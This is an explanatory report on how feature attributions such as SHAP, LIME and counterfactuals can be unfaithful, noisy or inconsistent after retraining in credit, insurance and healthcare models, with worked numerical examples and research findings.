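# Reliability requirements for model explanations in credit, insurance and healthcare decisions

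## What is a feature attribution, and in what ways can it be unreliable?

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much an input contributed to a statistical model's prediction. Lenders, insurers and health organisations use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs and which patients need attention first. Many of these models are too complicated for a person to read, so organisations often compute attributions afterwards and present the inputs with the largest numbers as the explanation. Such an explanation can be unreliable in several ways. The least obvious is that when a lender trains the same kind of model again on much the same data, the decision about a given person can stay the same while the stated reasons for it change.

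### From a loan application to a written reason

Credit is a convenient first example because a single case shows the whole path from data to explanation. It is also a common use of AI. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of industry respondents had taken AI credit risk modelling to the pilot stage or beyond.

Suppose an applicant with a low income and heavy debts asks a bank for a personal loan. The bank has records of past loans, each containing some inputs, or features (such as income, debts and missed payments), and the outcome, which is whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm searches these records for a rule that predicts the outcome from the inputs. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting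 was the most common kind of model, with 32% of all reported uses. Gradient boosting builds its rule from many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it.

Training usually involves random choices, such as which past loans are used to build each tree. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices, so the same seed, data and code normally produce the same model. Retraining means fitting the model again with a new seed, updated data or a changed procedure. Banks routinely retrain models as new repayment records come in.

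Suppose the trained model scores the application from 0 to 1, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. The applicant scores 0.20, so the bank refuses. Separate software then computes an attribution for each input. Income has the most negative attribution, followed closely by debt. The bank's system ranks the inputs by attribution, selects the most negative one or few, and looks up a stock sentence for each, such as "income too low for the amount requested".

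The letter includes the sentences but leaves out the numbers. This makes the explanation more fragile than the attribution it is based on, because two inputs with almost equal attributions must still be ranked, and a slight change in the numbers can swap them or push one off the list.

In motor insurance, the model's output typically feeds into a price, so the explanation may concern a premium rather than a refusal. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, repeats an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors in which a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Percentages like these give the size of each attribution but not its sign, so the customer cannot tell which of the three factors raised the premium. The customer also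 cannot tell what premium the insurer was comparing it with.

In a hospital, a model might estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating over the next day, and the software might show next to the score that a fast heart rate and low blood pressure raised it. A clinician usually reads this explanation, rather than the patient.

### How SHAP divides a score

A real credit model may have dozens of inputs or more, but an invented model with two is enough to show the arithmetic. It sorts applicants into four groups:

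| Income | Debt | Share of applicants | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Low | 37.5% | 0.70 | Approve |
| Lower | Low | 12.5% | 0.70 | Approve |
| Higher | Heavy | 37.5% | 0.60 | Approve |
| Lower | Heavy | 12.5% | 0.20 | Refuse |

Anyone can read this model straight from the table, so it needs no further explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call a model "interpretable" only if a person can follow its inner workings, as with a small decision tree. For other models, firms rely on post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after training.

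SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of post hoc methods that use a formula from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is on the team. In SHAP the inputs are the team, and the thing to divide is the gap between this applicant's score and a reference score. The attribution of input *i* is

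$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the average score for someone who shares the applicant's values on the inputs in *S*. The bracket is the change in the average score when input *i* is also known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The formula therefore gives the average change in the score from revealing input *i*, taken over every order in which the applicant's inputs could be revealed one at a time.

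Two inputs can be ordered in only two ways. The average score is 0.60 over all applicants, 0.45 for someone with a lower income and unknown debts, 0.50 for someone with heavy debts and unknown income, and 0.20 when both inputs are known.

- Income first: income moves the score from 0.60 to 0.45, a change of -0.15. Debt then moves it from 0.45 to 0.20, a change of -0.25.
- Debt first: debt moves the score from 0.60 to 0.50, a change of -0.10. Income then moves it from 0.50 to 0.20, a change of -0.30.

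Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of -0.225 for income and -0.175 for debt. They sum to -0.40, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.20 and the average score of 0.60. Income lowers the score more, so the letter would list it first.

A uniqueness theorem supports SHAP's use of Shapley's formula. Given *v*, the formula is the only division that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the attributions add up to the whole gap and that an input which never affects the score gets zero. But the theorem does not determine *v*, which depends on the baseline, the reference population or case against which SHAP measures the applicant.

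The average applicant can be replaced as the baseline by one typical approved applicant, who has a higher income and low debt and scores 0.70. If that person is given the refused applicant's income, the score stays at 0.70. If they are given the refused applicant's debts instead, it falls to 0.60, and with both it falls to 0.20. Income now accounts for either 0 or -0.40, depending on which feature is changed first, and averages -0.20. Debt accounts for -0.10 or -0.50, and averages -0.30. Debt now ranks first, although the model, the applicant and the formula have not changed. Both results are correct. The first explains why the applicant scored below the average, the second explains why the applicant was refused when a particular person was approved, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either comparison.

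### Local and global attributions

The attributions so far are local, meaning that they explain one prediction. A global attribution measures how much an input matters to the model's predictions in general. A common method is to compute SHAP values for everyone and average their absolute values. In the four-group model this gives 0.10 for debt and 0.075 for income, so debt is more important overall, although income contributed more to this refusal (with the average applicant as the baseline in both cases). A bank that based its refusal letters on a global ranking would give this applicant the wrong main reason.

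Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that global explanations matter more to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers. That seems right, but it also means that a validator can be satisfied with a model's global ranking of features and still know little about the reasons given to individual customers.

### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs on nearby inputs. The method goes through five steps:

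1. Take the applicant's inputs and make many slightly altered copies.
2. Run the complex model on each copy and record the score.
3. Weight the copies, so that those closest to the applicant count most.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a straight-line formula with few inputs, to the weighted scores.
5. Read the attributions from the coefficients of the simple model.

In the four-group model, the possible copies are the four rows of the table. If all four are weighted equally, the best straight-line fit assigns 0.30 to having low instead of heavy debt and 0.20 to having a higher instead of a lower income. If only the applicant's row and the two rows that differ from it in one respect are counted, the figures become 0.50 and 0.40. The analyst chooses how far the neighbourhood extends, and this choice affects LIME's attributions much as the choice of baseline affects SHAP's.

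A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. The usual method is to search for the smallest change that moves the score across the cut-off. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a person who was refused a loan with an annual income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. They also suggest that laypeople may find such explanations more useful than technical ones.

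A counterfactual does not divide the score among the inputs, so it is not strictly an attribution and does not show which input was the main reason. The refused applicant in the table has two counterfactuals. Lower debt would have brought the score to 0.70, and higher income would have brought it to 0.60. Either change would have reversed the refusal. Which change is "smaller" depends on how the analyst weighs a pound of income against a pound of debt.

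### Which methods firms report using

In a 2024 survey, the Bank of England and FCA found that 81% of UK financial firms using AI employed some explainability method, and over half used three or more. The most common methods were feature importance, at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%. The regulators describe feature importance as a general ranking of the inputs. It is therefore a global method and cannot by itself supply the reasons for an individual refusal.

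These shares count firms, not decisions. A bank that uses SHAP to check a fraud model is included in the 64% even if no customer ever receives a SHAP-based reason. The shares are also two years old, and AI use has spread since. Turner (2026) reports in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* that 86% of the 196 firms in the same regulators' 2026 survey were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the regulators cautioned that the two groups of respondents are not directly comparable.

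The situation in South Africa looks similar, though the evidence is thinner. According to the software company Azilen's summary of a report by the country's financial regulators, feature importance is the most common explanation method there, and 21% of institutions use no method at all. In their press release *Financial Sector Conduct Authority and Prudential Authority release report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the regulators encourage institutions to adopt recognised methods and give the attribution methods SHAP and LIME as examples. All of these figures describe financial firms and cannot be used as estimates for hospitals.

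### Five kinds of unreliability

**The explanation misdescribes the model.** Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually does. The equal-weight LIME fit above falls short of this. Its straight line predicts a score of 0.30 for the refused applicant, whose real score is 0.20. It also implies that a higher income always adds 0.20, while in the actual model income makes no difference to anyone with low debt. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this kind of inaccuracy first among the limits of explanation methods, citing a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. They add that a misleading explanation can look plausible, so a reader can't confirm that the reasons are accurate just by finding them sensible.

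**The same model and input can produce different explanations.** Exact SHAP values require the average score for every possible group of inputs. Two inputs make four groups, but thirty make more than a billion, so general-purpose versions of SHAP sample the groups instead. (Faster exact algorithms exist for tree-based models.) LIME also draws its altered copies at random. The resulting variation in explanations is called explainer noise. In an extreme case, a program that drew only one of the two orders in the worked example would rank debt ahead of income (-0.25 to -0.15) in half of its runs and income ahead of debt (-0.30 to -0.10) in the other half.

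Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured this noise. They trained models on four public datasets, two of them medical, and kept the models fixed while running each explanation method 50 times on each of 50 cases per dataset. This gave them a spread of attributions for every feature, and they measured how much the spreads of different features overlap. If the spreads for the top two features overlap heavily, another run could easily reverse their order. Their summary measure is the number of places, counting from the top of the ranking, for which the spreads stay clearly apart.

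SHAP did best. On two of the datasets its attributions were practically identical from run to run, and with a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) LIME did not match it in a single case. The gap was smaller on the heart disease data, where SHAP did at least as well as LIME in 74% of cases and LIME did at least as well as SHAP in 36%, with ties counting for both. DiCE, which generates several counterfactuals for each case, did worst of the three. On one dataset, random attributions did at least as well as DiCE in 96% of cases. These are small benchmark problems, and more samples reduce the noise in any of the methods, so the results are better evidence that explainer noise exists than of how large it is in a bank.

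**An explanation can change sharply when the input barely changes.** Suppose two applicants differ only in their debts, which are 39.9% of income for one and 40.1% for the other. The model scores both at 0.20, but its trees split at 40%. The low score comes mostly from missed payments below that threshold and mostly from debt above it. The two applicants would get different reasons for nearly identical applications.

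Researchers disagree about how much of this to count as a fault. Some hold that similar cases should have similar explanations, a line of work that began with a 2018 paper by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola. Others object, as Conti and colleagues recount, that this assumes the model itself behaves similarly on the two cases. If the model switches from relying on one input to relying on another at 40%, an explanation that changed gradually across that threshold would be wrong.

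Two attribution methods can disagree about the same model. With the average applicant as its baseline, SHAP ranks income first for the refused applicant, at -0.225 against -0.175 for debt. LIME ranks debt first, at 0.30 against 0.20 for income. Neither calculation uses sampling and both explain the same model, so more computation would not resolve the disagreement. SHAP averages over the bank's actual applicants, most of whom have a higher income, while LIME in this set-up gives all four groups equal weight.

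Disagreement matters most when whoever gives the explanation has an interest in what it contains. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Sebastian Bordt and others (2022), who argue that post hoc methods are ineffective in such settings because they are ambiguous, can be manipulated and cannot supply a unique true reason. A bank that preferred to write "too much debt" over "income too low" could, without miscalculating anything, get that answer from the four-group model by choosing LIME, or by keeping SHAP and changing the baseline.

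**The explanation changes on retraining.** Suppose the bank retrains its model, and the only change is that people with a higher income and heavy debts now score 0.52 instead of 0.60. They are still above the cut-off, so every applicant gets the same decision as before, and the refused applicant still scores 0.20. But the average score is now 0.57, and the average for someone with heavy debts and unknown income is 0.44. With the same kind of baseline as before, Shapley's formula gives -0.18 for income and -0.19 for debt. The main reason in the letter therefore changes from income to debt, although neither the applicant's circumstances nor the applicant's score has changed. Retraining consistency is the degree to which an explanation of the same case stays the same when the model is retrained, and here the order of the reasons is inconsistent.

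### Why passing one test does not imply passing another

Consistency is desirable in an explanation, but it is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model. For example, a program could print "income, then debt" for every refused applicant, whatever the model does. Its output would stay the same across repeated runs, small changes to the input and retraining of the model, yet it would not describe the model.

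An explanation can also be faithful but change when the model is retrained. In the retraining example, both sets of SHAP values are exact. They differ because the two models treat well-paid, heavily indebted applicants differently, and a faithful explanation of the second model has to reflect that. Requiring both perfect faithfulness and perfect retraining consistency therefore places requirements on the models as well as the explanation method. Agreement between methods is a weak check too. SHAP and LIME both alter inputs and measure how the score changes, so both can go wrong in the same way when the altered inputs describe people who are very unlikely to exist.

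Writers use "stability" for several of these properties, which makes them easy to confuse. Conti and colleagues use it for the absence of explainer noise, but in most of the earlier work they review, it means resistance to small changes in input. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list "instability and sensitivity" among the limits of explanation methods, by which they mean sensitivity to changes in input; their list has no separate entry for retraining. The 72% of AI-using firms that told the Bank of England and FCA they monitor "model robustness and stability" were describing how they track a model's effectiveness, which need not involve explanations.

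SHAP may be more stable than LIME when both are run repeatedly on the same model, but a lender mainly needs to know whether explanations will change when the bank trains its next model. Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times per case, always on the same trained model. More runs on that model could not detect a change that appears only after retraining.

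## Why should an explanation survive retraining?

When the bank in the worked example retrained its model, the applicant's score stayed at 0.20 but the main reason for the refusal changed from income to debt. Whether this is a fault depends partly on what the applicant wanted the reason for. The argument that it is a fault has three premises:

1. People use explanations to correct errors, contest decisions and change their circumstances.
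2. They often act after the organisation has replaced the model.
3. If the reason changes although the person, the world and the organisation's policy have not, then it reported an accident of training.

If all three are true, some people will spend time or money acting on a reason that another run of the same training software would not have produced. This is an argument about what explanations ought to achieve, and it does not show that any law requires them to stay consistent across retraining.

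### What people do with a reason

Retraining matters least to someone who is correcting an error. Suppose the bank recorded the applicant's income wrongly. The applicant reads that income was the main reason and spots the mistake, and the bank rescores the application, probably within weeks and with the same model. If the mistake was in the debt record instead, a letter that gave only income would not help. But that letter would have left out a factor of almost equal weight, a fault that would exist even if the bank never retrained. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, observe that counterfactuals, like the reasons US credit laws require, highlight some features and withhold others.

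Someone who contests a decision also needs to know about the model that made it. Retraining causes problems for them mainly when the review is slow and the bank checks the complaint against a newer model. The applicant may then send evidence about income and get a reply about debt.

Researchers use the word recourse for the steps a person can take to get a better decision later. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that improving a debt-to-income ratio can take months, while a degree takes years and raises a salary only after a further delay. When the person reapplies, the application goes to whatever model the bank is using by then. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) study which training choices preserve explanations. They give the example of an applicant who works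 to raise a low salary, only for an update to make the credit score the primary factor.

### Credit, insurance and healthcare

The argument applies best to credit decisions, because refused applicants have a strong motive to act on the reason they are given, they need time to do so, and banks routinely retrain their models in the meantime.

Insurance customers may see an explanation change when they renew. Suppose a customer learns that driving history had the largest impact on a motor premium, drives carefully for a year, and then learns from the renewal notice that location had the largest impact. This customer can compare the two notices, which a refused borrower who goes to another bank cannot do. But the change is harder to interpret. Repair costs may have risen in the customer's area (a change in the world), or the insurer may have decided to take on less business there (a change in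 policy). The third premise covers only the part of the change that remains after accounting for these causes, and the customer cannot separate that part out. Careful driving may still have helped, since driving history can lower the premium even when it has only the second-largest impact.

In a hospital, the model usually won't change while an individual patient's explanation is still in use. A warning that someone may deteriorate over the next day calls for action within hours, and the hospital is unlikely to replace the model in that time. But clinicians rely on explanations for longer, because they see them for many patients and learn from them what the software responds to. If an update moves heart rate from first to third in the list of factors for the same kind of patient, a clinician may wrongly conclude that today's patient differs from last month's. Anyone comparing two versions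 of the software faces the same difficulty.

Explanations can also be sensitive to small changes in input, even when the model has not been retrained. A clinician comparing two similar patients under the same model could get different explanations. Cina, Repetto and colleagues warn that this sensitivity may lead to misdiagnosis or inappropriate treatment.

### When is a changed reason arbitrary?

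The worked example did not say why the retrained model gave well-paid people with heavy debts a lower score. If the bank changed only the random seed, it learned nothing new about borrowers, and the stated reason switched from income to debt by accident. If new repayment records instead showed that these people had started to default more often, the scores and attributions would be the same as in the first case, but debt would be the better-supported reason. A bank that kept writing "income" would then be ignoring what it had learned.

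Retraining can also change the decision. If the applicant's new score were 0.55, the bank would approve the loan and have no refusal to explain. A decision that depends on the seed may well be objectionable, but keeping the reasons consistent would not remove that dependence.

So the third premise applies only when the decision stays the same and the new model reflects no new information. Researchers can easily arrange these conditions in an experiment, but a bank will find it hard to tell when they hold, because a routine update changes both the data and the random choices made in training. One way to separate their effects is to retrain the model several times on the old data with different seeds. If the main reason for the decision already varies among those models, a different reason after the update is weak evidence that the new data revealed anything.

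In *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, Hancox-Li argues that explanations should be robust to slight changes in the input to the extent that we want them to find real patterns in the world. The same reasoning seems to apply to retraining. The statement "the model relied on your income" can be true of one model only. But "people with incomes like yours tend not to repay" is a claim about borrowers, and a bank has little ground for making it if it appears or disappears when the model is retrained with a different random seed.

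*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) notes that even if a bank always uses the same seed, the instability still appears on retraining, auditing or model comparison, which are all routine in regulated settings. A fixed seed makes a chance result repeatable, but it adds no support for the stated reason.

### How often does advice fail after retraining?

The most direct evidence concerns counterfactual explanations, because they can also serve as advice. A researcher can generate a counterfactual from one model, retrain the model, and check whether the new version would approve someone who made exactly the suggested change.

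Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, did this with neural networks on six public datasets. For each dataset, they trained a base network and generated counterfactuals from it, then trained 100 more networks that differed only in the random seed and another 100 that each left out one randomly chosen training record. The invalidation rate is the average share of retrained networks that no longer give the promised outcome. The table shows the rates for a standard method that searches for the smallest total change to the inputs. The last column shows the effect of their proposed method, Stable Neighbor Search. It starts from an existing counterfactual and looks nearby for a point where the network is confident and its output changes slowly.

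| Data | New seed | One record removed | New seed, with Stable Neighbor Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 56% | 41% | 7% |
| Taiwanese credit default | 78% | 30% | 4% |
| US home equity credit (HELOC) | 43% | 30% | 0% |
| Warfarin dosing | 35% | 44% | 0% |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 29% | 7% | 1% |

The worst result was on the sixth dataset, which concerns seizures, where 94% of another method's counterfactuals failed in both tests. Some methods did much better. One that searches for counterfactuals resembling real cases had a failure rate of 15% on the HELOC data with new seeds, and 1% on the warfarin data.

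Counterfactuals are fragile because a search for the smallest change stops just past the cut-off, where a slight movement of the boundary can undo the result. Asking for a larger change may not fix this, because a deep network can have many boundaries, and moving away from one may bring the applicant closer to another. Black and colleagues found that the size of the change explained at most 17% of the variation in invalidation rates, and 6% or less on five of the six datasets. More stable counterfactuals still tended to require larger changes. Stable Neighbor Search made the average change about seven times as large on the HELOC data and two and a half times as large on the German data.

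Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) found similar results in *Robust to Which Model Change?*. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets and altered each network in eight ways, including new seeds, resampled data, different architectures and small random adjustments to its parameters. They then tested every set of counterfactuals on 200 changed models. On average, standard counterfactuals survived only 52% of the changes on the HELOC data and 59% on diabetes data.

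The changed models were similar to the originals. On average across the four datasets, a new seed altered 4.6% of predictions on ordinary test cases. A bank that compared the decisions of its old and new models could therefore see close agreement even though much of its earlier advice was no longer valid.

Kostrzewa and Zięba also tested six methods designed to produce robust counterfactuals. RobX was the most robust, with at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals surviving each kind of change. On the HELOC data, its counterfactuals required input changes 2.2 times as large as the standard method's, or 3.1 times as large at a stricter setting that added almost no robustness. Another method came with a guarantee against small changes to the network's parameters. On breast cancer data, its counterfactuals survived 94% of such changes but only 11% of retrainings with a new seed, so a lender should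 check which changes a guarantee covers before relying on it.

All these rates are for neural networks, whereas UK financial firms most often report using gradient boosting. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work by Forel and others on random forests that treats a counterfactual's validity as a probability, because retraining is random. Researchers evidently think the problem also affects tree models, but the percentages above do not show how often.

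### Deleted records and a changing world

A lender may have to update a model because someone has asked it to delete their data, a right that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, asked how much damage such requests could do to other people's recourse. Using the HELOC data and records of US law students, they searched for the training records whose removal would invalidate the most advice. With a linear model, removing about five records invalidated up to 95% of recourses. With a mathematical approximation of a very wide neural network, it took roughly nine. (The abstract gives the number as two.)

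These are worst cases. Deleting records at random did far less damage, so a handful of ordinary requests is unlikely to ruin most of a lender's advice. However, Black and colleagues deleted a single record at random and still saw rates of 30% to 41% on credit data with the standard method, which suggests that deep networks can magnify changes that have little effect on simpler models. *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation* (Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes the resulting conflict between two rights, in which honouring one person's deletion request may invalidate an explanation already given to someone else. The paper proposes a way to generate explanations that withstand such deletions.

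Advice can also fail when the model stays the same. De Toni and colleagues simulated populations whose circumstances drift over time, as they would under inflation. They trained a network on data from the start of the period, kept it fixed, and generated advice for 250 people it had turned down. They checked whether the advice would still work if people completed it later. The advice failed more often under stronger trends, even with methods that build in a safety margin. They also proved that for any fixed margin, some combination of trend and delay will make the advice fail.

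Issuing new advice later does not fully solve this because, as De Toni and colleagues note, the new advice also takes time to carry out. Consistency across retraining would not help either, since the model in these simulations never changed. Some advice in real lending will fail for this reason, and those failures should not be counted against a retraining requirement.

### A reason can change while the advice still works

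These experiments test whether advice still works, not whether the main reason stays the same. In the original retraining example, the main reason changed, but both routes to approval still worked. Someone who cleared the debts would score 0.70, and someone who raised their income would score 0.52, just above the cut-off.

The main reason for a refusal can also stay the same after retraining while acting on it stops working. Suppose retraining lowers the score for a higher income with heavy debts from 0.60 to 0.48, and the score for a lower income with low debt from 0.70 to 0.60. The refused applicant still scores 0.20. With the average applicant as the baseline, Shapley's formula gives about -0.176 for income and -0.166 for debt, so income remains the main reason. But an applicant who responded by raising their income would now score 0.48 and be refused again.

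High invalidation rates for counterfactuals show that retraining moves decision boundaries enough to matter to people who act on the advice, but they are only indirect evidence about attributions. A bank that wants to know whether its stated reasons stay consistent after retraining has to measure that separately.

### Objections

**A notice should describe the model that made the decision.** If that model relied mainly on income, it would be false to give debt as the reason, even if most retrained models would have relied on debt. US law also concerns the reasons a creditor actually used. A bank therefore should not misreport reasons to keep its explanations consistent. But a reason such as "income too low" often both explains a past decision and suggests what to change before the next one. Whether that change helps will depend on later models. A bank could state the actual reason and then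 separately suggest a step that would probably still work after retraining.

**Consistency is worth having only in explanations that are already faithful and specific.** In the extreme case, a program that prints "income, then debt" for every refused applicant is perfectly consistent but useless. Vagueness is a more realistic worry. "Your credit profile" would survive almost any retraining because it covers dozens of inputs, but for the same reason it would tell the applicant very little.

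The case for explanations that survive retraining is weaker where nobody plans to act on them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that recourse explanations rest on hidden assumptions that undermine their ethical status, and that putting understanding first would better meet people's need to know why a system made its decision. If they are right, what happens to later models matters much less. But many applicants who ask why the bank refused them want to know how it judges people in their position. If the explanation depends on the random seed used in training, they learn about one training run and rather little about the bank.

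**An arbitrary decision may not wrong anyone.** Some philosophers accept that automated decisions can be arbitrary but deny that this alone is a moral problem. They consider a lender's decisions arbitrary when its method serves its own aims badly, for instance by turning away people who would have repaid. They argue that applicants have no right to a lender that pursues its profits efficiently, so an isolated arbitrary refusal does not wrong them. Presumably, then, an arbitrary reason for a refusal does not wrong them either.

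The same philosophers allow exceptions for promises and, more tentatively, for reliance. An employer that advertises the criteria for a job may owe something to people who applied because of them. A lender whose rejection letter gives "income too low" as the reason may likewise owe something to applicants if it knows they treat such letters as advice. The case for consistency can rest on this reliance without assuming that arbitrariness is wrong in itself.

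These philosophers see a more serious wrong when many lenders use the same model or data, because one arbitrary pattern can then shut a person out of most of the market. They suggest keeping several models of similar accuracy and choosing one at random for each decision. This would spread opportunity more widely, but it conflicts with consistency. The reasons an applicant received, and sometimes the decision itself, would depend on which model the lender drew, so acting on one model's reasons would give no assurance about the next model's decision.

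### The requirement that remains

Given these objections, explanations cannot reasonably be required never to change. But an organisation should not present an input as the main reason for a decision if retraining on equivalent data would often produce the same decision but rank another input first. When the bank in the worked example finds that income and debt trade places in this way, it can state both as reasons of similar weight, which is accurate for the model that made the decision and likely to remain accurate for the next one.

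Advice needs a separate, stricter test because the people who follow it are harmed when it fails. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a precise one: at least a chosen share of the models that retraining could plausibly produce, under different data samples, seeds or training settings, should agree on the better outcome. A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, whatever model it is then using. This would protect applicants from both retraining and changes in the world, but the lender would bear the risk that the old advice had become unsound.

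The requirement that an explanation survive retraining is strongest for a refused borrower, who may spend a year acting on a one-sentence explanation. At an insurance renewal, it applies only to changes that neither new costs nor a new pricing policy can account for. In a hospital, it mainly concerns software updates. Before installing one, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same past patients' records and tell clinicians if the reasons shown have changed.

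## Why do attributions change when a model is retrained?

Attributions change on retraining because many different models can fit the same records about equally well, and these models can divide the same prediction among the inputs in different ways. The simplest case has two inputs that carry identical information, such as an applicant's income in pounds and the same income in euros. Call them *a* and *b*, and suppose a developer has standardised both, which means rescaling them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are then equal for every applicant, so the models 10*a*, 10*b* and 5*a* + 5*b* always give the same prediction. For an applicant with *a* = *b* = -1 that prediction is -10, but the SHAP values differ:

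| Model | Prediction | Attribution of *a* | Attribution of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10*a* | -10 | -10 | 0 |
| 10*b* | -10 | 0 | -10 |
| 5*a* + 5*b* | -10 | -5 | -5 |

These figures come from a common version of SHAP that fills in an unknown input with values from all applicants, regardless of the known inputs. Each row is correct for its model. More records would not help a bank choose between the models, because their predictions match for every applicant. The reasons in a refusal letter would depend on which model the training algorithm happened to return.

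Many real inputs are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, though they are rarely identical. Correlation, written ρ, runs from -1 to 1. *The Attribution Impossibility* puts the correlation between income and debt-to-income ratio in lending data at about 0.7 to 0.85, ignoring its sign.

### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that predict about equally well on the same task. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman applied the name to what he called "the multiplicity of good models" (Breiman, 2001). Statisticians had noticed the effect since at least the 1980s, according to the website AIhub. Breiman was arguing against colleagues who began by assuming how their data had arisen. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the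 Occam Dilemma* that if many different models fit equally well, a good fit cannot show which of them generated the data.

Later work applied the idea to explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, credit Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) with formalising the Rashomon set and showing that an input's importance can vary widely across it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, focus on noisy tabular data and write that many real datasets have many equally good models. Loan records are this kind of data, since two applicants with identical records may differ in whether they repay.

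The more strongly two inputs are correlated, the more attribution can shift from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. Suppose the outcome is 5*a* + 5*b* plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10, so even a perfect model has a mean squared error of 100. Moving an amount *d* from one coefficient to the other adds 2*d*²(1 - ρ) to the error. Suppose also that a bank treats all models within 1% of the lowest possible error as equally good. If *a* and *b* are uncorrelated, the coefficient of *a* can then be anywhere from about 4.3 to 5.7, with the two coefficients still adding up to 10. At ρ = 0.9 the range is 2.8 to 7.2, and if the inputs are identical, the coefficient can take any value.

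### Why no single ranking fits every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads also wrote *The Attribution Impossibility*, which contains a theorem about rankings of features. It concerns three properties that someone might want a ranking to have:

- The ranking follows every model. If a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- The ranking is the same for every model.
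- The ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem states that no ranking has all three properties if the Rashomon set contains two models that order some pair of features in opposite ways. To prove this, suppose income has a larger attribution than debt in one model and a smaller one in another. A ranking without ties has to put one of them first, say income. Because the ranking is the same for every model, it also puts income first for the second model, which contradicts that model's attributions. Putting debt first contradicts the first model's attributions in the same way.

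A computer has checked this proof, but its authors acknowledge in an appendix that the core result nearly restates its assumption. One fixed ranking cannot match two models that order features differently. The theorem therefore matters only if equally good models do order features in opposite ways.

The paper has an argument for this too. Suppose two features are interchangeable in the data, so that swapping them would leave all the statistical relationships the same. Take any model that gives them unequal attributions, and swap their roles inside it. The new model has the same expected error, but the two attributions have changed places. If the training algorithm also has no built-in preference for either feature, each order should come up in half of all retrainings. (This last step assumes that exact ties have zero probability, for which the paper gives only an informal argument.)

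This swap can also happen without correlation, since two unrelated features that matter equally could trade places when new records arrive. Correlation greatly widens the range of attributions that equally good models can give.

An organisation has to choose which property of its feature ranking to give up. It can rank features by the model it is using and accept that the order may change after retraining. It can fix one order permanently, but for interchangeable features that order would contradict half of the models. Or it can allow ties, as a bank does when it gives income and debt as reasons of similar weight. Averaging attributions over many retrained models also brings such features closer to a tie.

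### How boosted trees choose between similar inputs

Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, and the first tree in a gradient-boosted model happens to split on income. That split captures part of the signal the two inputs share, so both are less useful to the next tree, which corrects the first tree's errors. Caraker and colleagues argue that the remaining errors make later trees more likely to split on income again, and that its small early advantage grows over hundreds of trees. They call this first-mover bias.

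Caraker and colleagues use a simplified form of boosting to illustrate how an arbitrary early choice between correlated inputs can reinforce itself. Each step adds a fraction of a one-input linear fit. The outcome in their example is *A* plus noise, and *B* is correlated with *A*. After a first step that uses *A*, using *A* again reduces the error by 1/ρ² times as much as using *B*, or 1.23 times as much at ρ = 0.9. But that ratio was the same before the first step, because the outcome depends on *A* alone, so *A*'s lead comes from its real effect on the outcome and not from being chosen first. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that when both inputs contribute equally, this simplified boosting alternates between them and no lead develops. They attribute the lead in real boosted trees to splits at thresholds, trees with several levels, and the random restriction of which inputs each tree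 may use.

Their experiments are better evidence. They generated data with groups of five equally important inputs, correlated at 0.9, and measured what share of a group's total importance went to its top input. The share rose steadily as they added trees to a single boosted model, but stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among separate models and averaged the attributions.

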